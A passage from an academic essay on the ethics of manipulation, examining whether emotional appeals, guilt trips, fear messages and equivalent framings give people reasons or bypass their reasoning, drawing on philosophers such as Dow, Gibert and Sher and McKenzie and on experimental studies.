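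One of Fischer's examples is a guilt trip. Your grandmother tells you on the phone how lonely she has been since her husband died. Then she asks, in a pitiful and slightly accusing tone, when you are finally going to visit. Everything she says is true, and you may see what she is doing, but you still feel guilty and look at your calendar. Fischer calls this manipulation but does not condemn her, since it may simply be how she is able to express her needs.

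By this definition, Irving manipulates Tonya in both versions of GUILT, and the campaign in WARNING manipulates smokers by making cigarettes repulsive. Fischer could add that the campaign is unobjectionable because it is honest and helps smokers. But then calling it manipulative means only that it works on people's feelings, which we already knew. The definition also describes guilt incompletely. Fischer distinguishes between choosing something because it is good in itself, because it is useful and because it is pleasant, and he associates manipulation with pleasantness. Yet guilt also presents Y as wrong, a claim Tonya can assess, besides making it unpleasant.

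Fischer mentions a survey he conducted with a colleague in marketing, in which respondents did not regard manipulation as necessarily deceptive, harmful or morally problematic. This is some evidence against defining manipulation as wrong. It is weaker evidence that the word is neutral, because most people would also say that lying is not necessarily wrong, yet calling someone a liar is still an accusation.

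### The cost of a blurred line

Fischer and Cohen both deny that there is a sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence. This fits the way people hesitate over deserved guilt trips, but it makes yes-or-no decisions harder. Faden and her colleagues wanted to know whether a patient had given valid consent, and a hospital has to answer that question yes or no. The hospital could choose a cut-off point, as the law does for adulthood, but the choice would depend on what medicine needs, and a court or an advertising regulator might choose differently.

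Disagreements also become harder to resolve. Two people could agree about everything Irving said, meant and brought about, and still give Cohen's criteria different weights. Cohen answers that perception determines which combinations of them count as manipulation, but Irving may think he is pleading with Tonya while she thinks he is manipulating her. Even agreement on how manipulative he was would not settle how badly he had behaved, since Cohen does not think manipulation is bad in itself.

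Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition of manipulation often matters less than finding the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether influence of that sort is a problem. Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against certain kinds of manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose.

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, goes further and argues that manipulation is never wrong simply because it is manipulation. When it is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right against interference. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, describes several of Gibert's supporting cases. A saleswoman shows a customer expensive suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking foolish risks.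 Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert does not think either wrongs anyone.

Parmer replies that people dispute the ethics of such tactics, and that the conventions of competition may permit tactics in a game that would be wrong elsewhere. Parmer also doubts that Gibert can avoid defining manipulation. To know what rights people have against interference, we need to know whether they have a right not to be manipulated, and that may depend on what manipulation is. In one of Gibert's cases, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert says Molly violates his right not to be misled. Parmer finds it arbitrary to rely on that right while denying that there is a right not to be manipulated. Parmer adds that if Gibert is right, "that's manipulative" is never a complaint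 in itself, and Gibert needs to explain why so many people think it is.

Gibert's approach works well for WARNING. We can ask whether smokers have a right not to see disturbing pictures without first deciding whether the pictures are manipulative. In GUILT, if Y is harmless and Irving persuades Tonya that it is wrong, she could appeal to the right not to be misled. If he openly sulks instead, it is harder to say what right he infringes, because friends are normally free to be bad company. Gibert's theory also covers only influence that does not work by giving people additional reasons. If a threatened sulk gives Tonya a reason, as a threatened fine would, the theory does not apply to it. So even if Gibert does not need to define manipulation, she still needs to say what counts as giving someone a reason.

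## Whether fear, guilt and hope respond to reasons

Most accounts of manipulation need a view about whether arousing an emotion can show someone a reason. Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, seems to hold both that it cannot and that it can. He begins by attacking earlier writers on rhetoric for mostly explaining how to put a judge into a certain frame of mind. He objects that arousing pity or anger has nothing to do with the facts of a case, and compares it to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He approves of courts, such as the Areopagus in Athens, that forbid speakers to stray from the point. Yet in the next chapter he lists stirring the audience's emotions as one of three ways a speech can persuade, and in the second book he explains at length how to do it.

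*Persuading Through Pity and Fear* (Lauritzen 2014) surveys attempts to explain this. Some scholars think Aristotle contradicted himself, and others think an editor combined texts from different periods of his life. Lauritzen argues that Aristotle objected only to emotional influence that is foreign to the case. Aristophanes had already mocked such influence in *The Wasps*, where a dog stands trial at home and the defence brings out his puppies to win pity. The puppies may well deserve pity, but their whimpering is not evidence that their father is innocent.

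The philosopher Jamie Dow had reached a similar conclusion in *A supposed contradiction about emotion-arousal in Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2007). On his reading, the opening chapter is about set pieces that teachers of rhetoric supplied and a speaker could use whatever the facts were, not about emotions at all. A review of Dow's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains how this fits the image of the carpenter's rule. A straight rule can confirm that a piece of work is straight, and a clear-headed juror's verdict can likewise confirm that a speaker was right, but not if the speaker has first warped the juror's judgement.

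What counts as foreign to the case depends on what the audience has to decide. Pity for a defendant's children is irrelevant to whether he committed the crime, but it may be relevant to how long he should spend in prison.

### Emotions as premises

Dow (2019), in *The Persuasive Use of Emotions*, develops this reading of Aristotle into a general argument about legitimate persuasion. It runs roughly as follows:

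1. Persuasion should convince people on grounds that help to justify what the speaker wants them to believe.
2. Persuasion need not be dispassionate.
3. So arousing an emotion must sometimes help to justify a belief.
4. It can do this by supplying a premise from which the audience infers the belief.
5. A premise supplied in this way justifies a conclusion only if people draw the conclusion from it, accept the premise as true or likely, and have good grounds for accepting it.
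6. So the emotions in legitimate persuasion must represent things as being a certain way, involve accepting that they are that way, and be open to justification by evidence.

Dow argues that persuasion need not be dispassionate, using the example of Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech for women's rights in Akron, Ohio. Truth told her audience that she had ploughed, reaped and chopped, and could carry as much as any man. She also made fun of men who feared that women would take too much if they got their rights. It is hard to believe that she ought to have left her listeners unmoved. Dow adds that a rule against emotion would favour white middle-class men, who tend to speak less emotionally, over people who already have less of a say.

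In his reconstruction, each emotion in the speech marks a step in an argument. Listeners admire women for what they contribute. They become indignant that society treats such people as inferior, and they find the opposition ridiculous. They conclude that they should not oppose women's suffrage, since doing so would be unjust and absurd. Their indignation rests on evidence, because it would have no basis if women had not done the work or if society already treated them as equals.

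Dow admits that a listener could follow the same argument calmly. One might therefore accept that persuasion can be passionate but deny that the passion justifies anything. On that view, listeners form a belief on the evidence and also have a feeling, but only the belief persuades them. Dow replies that this doesn't fully capture our sense that the emotion itself plays an important part in persuading us. This reply appeals to intuition, and he concedes that only empirical research could show what happens in an audience's minds.

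Still, his model explains what it would mean for an emotion to give someone a reason. A juror who fears Smith sees him as dangerous. That Smith is dangerous might be a reason to think him guilty, though not a very strong one, but the juror's fear is not itself a reason. The fear can support a verdict only as well as the evidence that Smith is dangerous does.

Some philosophers compare emotions to perceptions, which can justify beliefs without needing justification themselves. Michael Brady objects, with an example that Dow borrows, that if a bull with sharp horns is charging at you, the horns and the charge are good evidence of danger and your fear adds none. This seems right when people know what they are reacting to. But Thomason, in *How Should We Feel about Recalcitrant Emotions?*, mentions people whose unease led them to leave situations that were in fact unsafe, though they had no concrete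 evidence of danger. When someone can't say what she has noticed, her unease may be the best evidence she has.

Brady thinks emotions keep our attention on their objects and make us look for reasons that bear on them. Dow doubts that this explains legitimate persuasion, because whether a speaker had persuaded people legitimately would then depend on what those people found when they looked. He thinks it should depend on the grounds the speaker gave them.

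But Brady's idea fits WARNING better than Dow's. The smoker already knows the damage smoking does, so the picture seems to supply no new premise. Dow could reply that it supplies one many smokers have never really accepted, such as that avoiding the damage is worth the misery of quitting. But a smoker who accepts even that and still smokes already has all the premises, so the picture can help her only by keeping her attention on them or by strengthening her motivation. Dow deals with persuading people to believe things, but many emotional appeals are aimed at people who already believe them.

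### Emotions that persist against judgement

An emotion is recalcitrant when it conflicts with the person's considered judgement. Thomason discusses a well-known example from Patricia Greenspan. A man who was once attacked by a rabid dog is afraid of all dogs, including Fido, whom he knows well and judges to be harmless. If fearing Fido involves accepting that Fido is dangerous, the man believes a contradiction. Yet he doesn't seem that irrational. Sabine Döring, whom Dow cites, points out that he is nowhere near as irrational as someone who asserts "It is raining, but I don't believe it."

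This is not a serious problem for Dow, because he claims only that emotions that persuade legitimately involve accepting their content as true. People can pity Anna Karenina without believing that she existed, and can fear Fido without believing that he bites, but such feelings cannot justify a conclusion. If a neighbour lets Fido sit by the gate to keep the man out of a shared garden, the neighbour has given the man no premise that he accepts, and the fear works purely as a lever. The same is true in GUILT if Tonya is certain that Y is harmless and Irving still makes her feel guilty about it.

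Emotions can respond to reasons even though they sometimes persist despite contrary evidence. Beliefs can persist in the same way, as when parents still think their child is honest after the child has stolen repeatedly, but this doesn't show that beliefs in general are unresponsive to evidence. Dow's argument relies on the fact that people can come to feel an emotion because of evidence and often stop feeling it when the evidence changes.

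Thomason goes further and argues that the man may have a reason to fear Fido, since Fido belongs to the type of animal that once nearly killed him. That experience makes his fear understandable, but it is less clear that it makes Fido dangerous. If one bad experience were enough to make fear of every similar thing reasonable, the neighbour with the dog at the gate could claim to be reminding the man of a danger.

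When emotion and judgement conflict, the judgement is sometimes wrong. Huckleberry Finn, whose compassion Dow mentions as a justified emotion, helps Jim escape from slavery although he thinks he ought to turn him in. Someone who appealed to Huck's compassion would be working against his considered judgement, but would hardly be leading him away from the reasons he had. So to tell whether an emotional appeal is manipulative, we need to know whether the emotion fits the situation as well as whether the target agrees with it.

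### What makes an emotion fit

Fear fits whatever threatens to harm oneself or what one cares about. Thomason objects that people also fear things that are merely creepy or uncanny, such as a harmless spider with hairy legs. One could answer that this reaction is closer to disgust. The difference matters for WARNING, because a photograph of a diseased lung can arouse either emotion. Fear of what smoking does to the lungs fits the facts, but disgust may only reflect a dislike of seeing internal organs, since a photograph of a healthy lung might disgust people nearly as much.

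Guilt is fitting when one has done wrong. If Tonya has not yet done Y, a pang of guilt at the thought of doing it is fitting if doing Y would be wrong. Someone else's unhappiness is not enough to make guilt fitting. Janice's father told her that her parents would be sick with fear if she went to New York. She has reason to be sorry about their fear, but she has reason to feel guilty only if going would wrong them. Guilt trips often depend on blurring this difference, because it is much easier to show that someone is upset than that anyone has wronged them.

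FAMINE can raise the same problem. The children's suffering is a reason for sadness, whoever is to blame. The speaker may also try to make the listener feel guilty, but guilt fits only if the listener had a duty to help and failed to, and even a vivid description of hungry children doesn't show that the listener did either.

Hope fits a good outcome that is possible but not certain. A patient would be mistaken to hope for a recovery that has become impossible or that would bring no benefit. The patient in CLINIC makes neither mistake, but her hope can easily grow into confidence that the odds don't support. In a passage that Dow translates, Aristotle observes that when people are eager and hopeful, a pleasant prospect seems to them both likely and good.

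### Proportion

An emotion can have the right object and still be too strong or too weak. Imagine two leaflets about different operations that can cause the same permanent disability. Both use the same photograph and tell the same patient's story, but one gives the risk of disability as 1 in 20 and the other as 1 in 20,000.

Out of 20,000 patients, the first operation would disable 1,000 and the second would disable one. Suppose the disability is as bad as losing ten years of healthy life. The average loss per patient is then six months for the first operation and a little over four hours for the second. If the photograph and the story make readers of both leaflets equally afraid, at least one group's fear is out of proportion, even though both leaflets state the risk correctly.

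When two harms are equally bad, people should be more afraid of the more likely one, but the first group need not be a thousand times as frightened. Feelings have no such scale, and terror on that level would help nobody. Readers of the second leaflet should also not be so afraid that they refuse an operation they otherwise have good reason to want.

Thomason doubts that there is a right amount of fear. A bear attack can do terrible damage, but grizzlies injure only about one visitor in 2.7 million at Yellowstone National Park. She sees no non-arbitrary way to decide whether a hiker's fear should depend on how bad an attack would be or on how unlikely it is. Multiplying the two, as in the example of the leaflets, is a rule for making decisions, and it isn't obvious that feelings should follow it. Her doubt is reasonable when people have to weigh severity against likelihood, and they may then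 also disagree about who should judge. It doesn't affect the leaflet example, where only the likelihood of the harm differs.

### Emotions that crowd out other facts

Even a fitting and proportionate emotion can leave someone worse informed. Suppose 1 patient in 20 dies during an operation, and 8 in 20 die within a year without it. A patient who fears the operation fears a real danger. But if the surgeon describes a death on the operating table in detail and mentions the disease only in passing, the patient may be too preoccupied to compare the two risks, and may turn down the safer option. Noggle allows for this by setting separate ideals for emotion, that it should fit and that it should make facts stand out only as far as they are relevant.

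If Brady is right, her fear will also make her want to find out more. But she will probably read about deaths in surgery, because that is what she is afraid of, and the more she learns about them the less she may think about the disease. It can help to calm her down, or to describe the disease just as vividly so that her feelings respond to both dangers.

An incidental emotion, such as Jill's anxiety in LAYOFF, has nothing to do with the decision. Writing out the inference, as Dow's model suggests, shows that her anxiety gives her no reason to give in to Jack. The premise "I may lose my job" does not support the conclusion "we should spend the holidays with your family."

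Being anxious can, however, be a reason to put off a decision, because anxious people may decide badly. Jill might sensibly tell Jack that she is too worried to discuss the holidays tonight. Her anxiety would then be a reason to wait, but still not a reason to favour either family.

Aristotle observed that the same facts look different to friendly and hostile people. This happens whether or not the feeling is relevant, so the fact that an emotional appeal changes people's minds does not show that they are responding to a reason. A better test is to change the reasons and see whether the effect of the appeal changes too.

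### Experiments on fear appeals

Researchers have come closest to running this test on appeals to fear, because they have often varied what the message says about the threat and the remedy. If a remedy doesn't work, the danger gives people no reason to adopt it, however frightened they are.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), the largest review, combined 248 samples with 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a fear appeal with those of people who received a less frightening message or none. On average, fear appeals moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards the recommendation. This means that a randomly chosen person from the fear group would score higher than one from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect.

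The effect was larger when the message presented the threat as severe and the audience as susceptible to it. It was also larger when the message said that the remedy works or that people can carry it out. Messages without such assurances were less effective, but they did not backfire on average.

People should respond to the size of a danger, and the results suggest that they do, but the messages did not always vary the danger itself. In one of the experiments, women read that one woman in fourteen develops breast cancer. The version that emphasised susceptibility added that every woman may therefore get it and that "You also run that risk!" The reader could have worked out both points from the figure. Adding them might help her grasp that the figure applies to her, or it might just alarm her, and we could not tell which from a larger effect on her behaviour.

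The evidence on remedies is more informative. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Unlike Tannenbaum and colleagues, they separated statements that the remedy works from statements that people can carry it out. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 standard deviations on intentions and behaviour when they included a statement that the remedy works, and 0.18 when they included nothing about whether it works. Telling people they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference.

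People respond differently depending on whether the remedy works, which is some evidence that frightened people still take account of reasons. If fear simply pushed them into doing whatever came next in the message, this should not matter. However, when the message cast doubt on the remedy, the average effect was 0.23, no lower than when the message did not discuss the remedy at all. People who respond to reasons should presumably be put off by hearing that a precaution is unreliable. But this estimate comes from only 17 comparisons, with 1,311 people, and is too imprecise to show that the doubts did not put people off.

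Results vary a great deal between experiments. In an experiment by Smerecnik and Ruiter, some people read that condoms can prevent HIV infection, and others read that infection is possible even with a condom. Both statements are true. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculate that the fear appeal raised intentions by 0.76 standard deviations in the first group and lowered them by 0.19 in the second, though each estimate rests on only 30 people. In a larger experiment by Wong and Cappella, the effect was 0.81 with encouraging information about the remedy and almost zero without it. But in an experiment by Wurtele and Maddux, a fear appeal with no such information had the largest effect.

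The comparison between remedies also has a general weakness, because most of the 158 comparisons come from different studies, which may have differed in many other ways. Bigsby and Albarracín found only 19 comparisons that varied both the threat and the information about the remedy within a single study. Most of those changed what people read about the remedy and about their own abilities at the same time, so they cannot show which made the difference.

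In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok found only six experiments that varied threat independently of efficacy (whether the remedy works and whether people can carry it out) and measured actual behaviour. In these, too, the effect of the threat depended on efficacy. Evidence on behaviour is even scarcer in vaccination research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles, only one of which measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated if it included a fear appeal.

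*The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) combined 13 experiments with a total of 3,044 people. Threatening messages about driving made people much more afraid, with a correlation of 0.64 between seeing the message and feeling fear, but had no significant effect on how they drove in the laboratory. Fear is therefore not a very reliable lever for changing behavior. This doesn't show that fear responds to reasons, though, because the drivers may have had good reason to slow down and ignored it.

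*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes a popular theory in health communication, the extended parallel process model. According to this theory, people who believe they can avert a threat try to control the danger, while people who doubt this try to control their fear, for example by avoiding the message or playing the danger down. Only those who try to control the danger are doing what the danger gives them reason to do. But if nothing can be done about the danger, it may be quite reasonable to avoid a frightening message.

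Few of these studies can show that fear itself changed people's minds. Only 71 of the 248 in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues measured fear, usually just to check that the message was frightening. A message about a severe threat and an effective remedy contains an argument as well as an emotional appeal, and the argument might persuade people who feel hardly any fear. The experiments also measure how people respond to the reasons a message gives, whether or not those reasons are real, so a campaign that lied about its remedy could expect much the same response as an honest one, as long as people believed it.

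### Guilt appeals and single victims

Guilt appeals have smaller effects. The meta-analysis *When guilt works* combined 26 studies with 7,512 people and found an average effect of 0.19 standard deviations across guilt, attitudes, behaviour and other outcomes. The effect varied with how far the message presented people as responsible and with whether it recommended a way to make amends. Guilt should respond to responsibility, but a message can present people as responsible for something that isn't their fault, and an average over many messages doesn't show how often the guilt was deserved.

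Research has raised doubts about whether sympathy is proportionate to need. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people to complete a survey and then asked them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave more than twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of hungry people. When the researchers first told participants that people tend to give more to identifiable victims, donations to Rokia fell, but donations to the statistical victims did not rise.

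If sympathy followed the amount of suffering, millions of hungry people should arouse at least as much sympathy as one girl. The speaker in FAMINE might reply that Rokia's story makes people feel what the statistics should have made them feel, and that their mistake is caring too little about the millions. The experiment fits this reply as well as the view that Rokia's story makes people care too much. Participants gave less after thinking about the difference, but that doesn't show that giving less was more reasonable.

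Later work suggests that the difference is much smaller than the original experiment implied. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found an average correlation of only 0.05 between an identifiable victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the 2007 study with about a thousand participants and found no effect. A single child's story may still move donors in some circumstances, but these results are weak evidence that people generally disregard numbers when they feel sympathy.

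### An emotional film that people could avoid

In *Giving as a Self-Control Problem*, Figueroa, Mol and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they wanted to be moved, which none of the experiments above did. They recruited 1,400 people in the United Kingdom, who did a short task for a one-in-five chance of winning £5. Participants then chose whether, if they won, they would keep all the money or keep £1 and have £8 go to Save the Children.

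Before deciding, everyone watched a two-minute video. Each person first read descriptions of two videos and said which they would rather see. One was always about how grass grows. For about 400 people, the other was a Save the Children film in which a girl's city turns into a war zone. For others, it was a direct request from the charity's head of fundraising or a film about ocean waves. A computer gave people the video they preferred 60% of the time and the other one 40% of the time, so the researchers could compare people who had the same preference but saw different videos.

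The film about the girl made people 18 percentage points more likely to donate. The direct request made them 10 points more likely to donate, and the film about waves made no difference. The gap between the film about the girl and the direct request was not statistically significant, so much of the film's effect may have come from pressure to give rather than from compassion.

When given the choice, 58% of people chose the video about grass over the film about the girl. In the other groups, 46% chose it over the direct request and 42% over the film about waves. Most of those who turned down the film about the girl said they wanted to avoid the emotions. Yet the film increased donations both among people who had wanted to avoid it and among people who had asked for it.

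Figueroa and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate that about 26% of the participants would donate after one video but not after the other. They infer from the model that about 60% of these people chose the film because they wanted to give and needed a push, while a smaller share avoided it so that it would not make them give. They also estimate that many participants did not foresee how the film would affect them.

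The model treats a decision as the sum of what a person prefers on reflection and what their present emotions favour, and it assumes that the film changes only the emotions. The researchers defend this assumption by pointing out that the film contains no information about the charity's work and no arguments for giving. But the smoker in WARNING learns no new facts either, and philosophers disagree about whether she can still come to appreciate a reason. If compassion helped some viewers to see how much £8 might matter to a child in a war, the film also changed what they preferred on reflection. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a temporary change in emotion, because it measured a single decision straight after the film. It would help to ask viewers a week later whether they still agreed with their decision.

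The film also raises a difficulty for Dow. It is a staged story, and the girl is played by an actress, so viewers who pity her are in the same position as readers who pity Anna Karenina. On his account, that pity cannot justify a donation. Pity for real children in wars could, since viewers believe those children exist and Save the Children may be able to help them. Viewers who gave £8 because the story made them think of those children were responding to a reason, unlike viewers who gave to get rid of an unpleasant feeling, although both donations did as much good.

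## Whether the choice of a frame tells the listener anything

In SURGERY, "90% survive" and "10% die" give the patient the same figure. Suppose the patient agrees to the operation after hearing the first but would have refused after hearing the second. Something other than the figure must have made the difference. It could have been a reason, despite appearances, if the surgeon's choice of words is itself evidence of something.

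### The disease problem

The best-known experiment on equivalent frames comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students at two North American universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain.

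Another 155 students read the same story but chose between a program under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain outcome, though it was the same as before. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university teachers and physicians.

Both programs save 200 people on average, so it is not a mistake to prefer either one. But the preference changes with the wording, and it should not. Tversky and Kahneman compare this to judging which of two mountains is taller, where moving to a different viewpoint should not change the answer.

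They explain the reversal with prospect theory, according to which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost makes less difference to them than the one before. The word "saved" makes people start from 600 deaths and count gains, while "die" makes them start from no deaths and count losses. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives. The felt gain from saving 200 people for certain is then about 14.1, and from a one-third chance of saving 600 it is a third of 24.5, or about 8.2, so people prefer the certain outcome. The felt loss from 400 certain deaths is 20, and from a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths it is about 16.3, so people prefer to gamble.

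If this is right, there is a simple argument that frames work as levers. A reason is a fact, and equivalent frames state the same facts. Someone who chooses differently when the frame changes is therefore not responding to a difference in reasons.

The argument does not establish whether the wording distorted both choices or only one, or which one. A patient might fear the operation too much on hearing "die" but see the risk accurately on hearing "survive". The frames in the disease problem may also not be strictly equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" does not say what happens to the other 400. This problem does not arise in SURGERY, because patients who do not survive die.

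### Information leakage

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie reject the argument for a different reason. It assumes that a listener learns only a statement's content. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, they accept that anything one can infer from "90% survive" one can also infer from "10% die". But the patient also knows which description the surgeon used, and using one is not equivalent to using the other. If surgeons tend to use the two descriptions in different circumstances, their choice is a clue to the circumstances. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

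Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore propose a stricter test of when a reaction to a frame is irrational. They call two frames information equivalent when the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which frame the speaker chose. Rationality requires the same response to both frames only if they are equivalent in this sense.

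Whether ordinary frames pass this test depends on how people talk. Sher and McKenzie suspected that speakers tend to mention whichever feature is more common than they expected. In one experiment, people rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five white sides and one black side, and others had one with five black sides and one white side. Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted all the dice, some towards black and some towards white. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side said how often black had come up, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. Three blacks in six rolls are more than one would expect from a die with one black side and fewer than from a die with five.

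Listeners seem to pick up on this pattern. In another experiment, the researchers gave people one full glass and one empty glass, and asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. After pouring, both glasses would fit either description, but people were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Questionnaires showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment, so few could have been trying to work out what the researchers meant.

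Besides expectations, a speaker's opinion of a team can affect the choice of words. Sher and McKenzie described a research team either as brilliant people attempting very hard projects or as thoroughly incompetent, but gave both teams the same rate of success. People were much more likely to report the brilliant team's record as a rate of success and the incompetent team's as a rate of failure. A manager who gives a team more money when its record is described as a rate of success may therefore be responding sensibly to what the wording suggests about the team.

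More recent evidence links framing effects to people's skill at connecting a speaker's wording with the speaker's beliefs. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied statements such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which treats boys as the standard. In their first experiment, 597 people read a report that compared either girls with boys or boys with girls, and then said which group was naturally better at mathematics. They also took a separate test, in which they had to work out which wording a prejudiced journalist would choose, or what a journalist's wording revealed about the journalist's beliefs. Those who had named the group that the report treated as the standard averaged 80% on this test, and the others averaged 70%.

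Some people also seemed to discount what they had inferred. Among those who did not cite the comparison as an influence, 77% thought boys were better when the report compared girls with boys, and 35% when it compared boys with girls. Among those who did cite it, the figures were 51% and 29%. In a second experiment, where no stereotype existed about the groups, the framing affected people who cited the comparison as much as those who did not.

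These results support the idea that listeners draw inferences from frames, although the difference in test scores is modest. They also show that a listener can correctly infer what a writer believes without gaining a good reason to agree. The wording may reveal that a writer thinks boys are better at mathematics, but the writer's prejudice is poor evidence about children's abilities.

### Limits of the leakage explanation

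Information leakage explains some framing effects better than others. It explains why a treatment seems better when someone describes its results in terms of survival, but it doesn't establish whether people's opinion of the treatment improves by the right amount. Sher and McKenzie claim only that the information justifies the direction of the shift.

The idea that the choice of a frame tells the listener something also doesn't clearly explain the experiment in which McNeil and her colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation. They used the same wording for both treatments, so a hint that the results were better than usual would have applied to both. It is hard to see why such a hint would have made surgery more attractive relative to radiation.

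The disease problem is also difficult. Sher and McKenzie ran a preliminary experiment in which people read complete descriptions of the programs, including how many would live and how many would die, said which they preferred, and then described the programs to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain outcome, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could therefore learn something about a speaker's preference from how the speaker described the certain outcome. But most people said of the gamble that 600 might be saved or 600 might die, and neither version of the original problem describes it that way. Sher and McKenzie say they don't know whether leakage is important in problems of this kind.

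Some evidence suggests that hints from the speaker's choice of frame don't fully explain framing effects. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, report that preferences reverse even when the same people answer both versions within a few minutes. By then, they have seen both wordings from the same experimenter, so neither gives them much of a hint about what the experimenter thinks. People who notice the conflict are puzzled. They want to be consistent, but even after rereading the problems, they want to avoid risk when the outcomes are described as lives saved and to gamble when they are described as lives lost. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to a perceptual illusion, which does not go away when one learns about it.

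So whether a frame gives people a reason depends on the frame. The evidence that a frame can do this is strongest for descriptions of a single feature of a single thing, such as the survival rate in SURGERY.

### When the surgeon always says "survive"

Suppose a patient knows that 90% of people survive an operation and, before the surgeon speaks, thinks there is a 0.5 chance that this rate is better than usual for that kind of operation. Surgeons say "survive" with probability 0.8 when the rate is better than usual and 0.4 when it isn't, and otherwise they say "die". These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Sher and McKenzie found.

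Bayes' rule gives the probability that the operation is better than usual once the patient has heard "survive":

(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67

If 50 of 100 operations are better than usual, and surgeons describe 40 of those 50 and 20 of the other 50 in terms of survival, then 60 patients hear "survive". Of these, 40, or two-thirds, are having a better-than-usual operation. Of the 40 patients who hear "die", only ten are, so hearing "die" should lower a patient's estimate of the chance that the operation is better than usual from 0.5 to 0.25.

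Suppose that one surgeon always says "survive" because more patients agree when they hear it. All 100 of this surgeon's patients hear the word, but only 50 are having a better operation. The word therefore gives them no information about their operation, and the probability that it is a better one should stay at 0.5. Patients who assume that this surgeon talks like other surgeons will raise it to 0.67. The word would normally be a reason to do so, but it misleads them here because this surgeon says it whichever operation they are having.

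If many surgeons do this, patients learn less from the word, even when a surgeon has chosen it informatively. Suppose half of all surgeons always say "survive", and patients know this but cannot tell which ones. Patients then hear the word for 90% of the better operations and 70% of the others, so hearing it should raise a patient's estimate only to about 0.56.

It also matters what the patient is deciding. If the operation is better than usual, that is a good reason not to look for another hospital. It is less clearly a reason to have the operation at all, because a patient who knows the odds with and without surgery does not need to know the odds for other operations. A patient might reasonably infer that the surgeon is skilled, or that things the figure leaves out will also go well. But if the word simply makes death seem more remote, that effect is not a response to reasons, even though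 the word also carries information.

The main accounts of manipulation differ on the surgeon who always says "survive." The patient thinks about what the surgeon has said and draws a conclusion, so the surgeon does not bypass the patient's reasoning in the strict sense. But on the hidden influence account, it matters that the patient doesn't know about the surgeon's habit. A patient who knew would learn nothing from the choice of word, though it might still influence them, as the disease problem suggests.

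On Noggle's original account, whether the surgeon is manipulating patients depends on what the surgeon intends. A surgeon who knows that the operation is ordinary, and says "survive" so that patients will think it better than usual, is manipulating them much as a liar does. But a surgeon who knows only that the word gets more patients to agree may never have thought about what they infer from it. The later Mistake Account fits this surgeon more easily, because the word works at least partly by making patients more confident than they should be. If the operation is in fact better than usual, patients no longer make this mistake, although they are still wrong about why the surgeon used the word.

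On Klenk's account, this surgeon is a manipulator whether or not the operation is better than usual, but a surgeon who chose the word to indicate an unusually good result is not. The pressure account does not apply.

Whether the surgeon is lying may depend on what "90% survive" literally means. Fisher (2020) uses pairs of frames like these in *Meaning and framing* to explore the boundary between what a sentence means and what hearers gather from its use. If "90% survive" literally meant that more patients survive than usual, it would be false when the operation's survival rate is average. If the patient merely infers this, the surgeon has said something true but misleading. The second description is more natural, because the surgeon could add "which is about average" without contradicting the first statement.

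### Nudges as reasons

Neil Levy uses a similar idea to defend nudges in general. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons. He therefore disagrees both with critics who complain that nudges bypass people's reasoning and with the many defenders who accept this but reply that something will bypass it anyway. In his view, a mental process counts as reasoning if its function is to respond to considerations according to their real force, even if it is quick and unconscious. Many nudges work as implicit recommendations, and it is often rational to follow a recommendation from someone who knows more than you do, even if you would have chosen differently without it.

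Levy discusses an experiment in which Aberegg, Haponik and Terry described a patient's symptoms to lung specialists, 54% of whom said they would order a scan. When other specialists read that the scan had already been ordered but not yet carried out, 71% let it go ahead. The researchers thought the earlier order should have made no difference, since the symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the symptoms call for. People who are tired or distracted tend to be more susceptible to nudges, and Levy similarly argues that they have reason to rely more on others while they are worse at judging for themselves.

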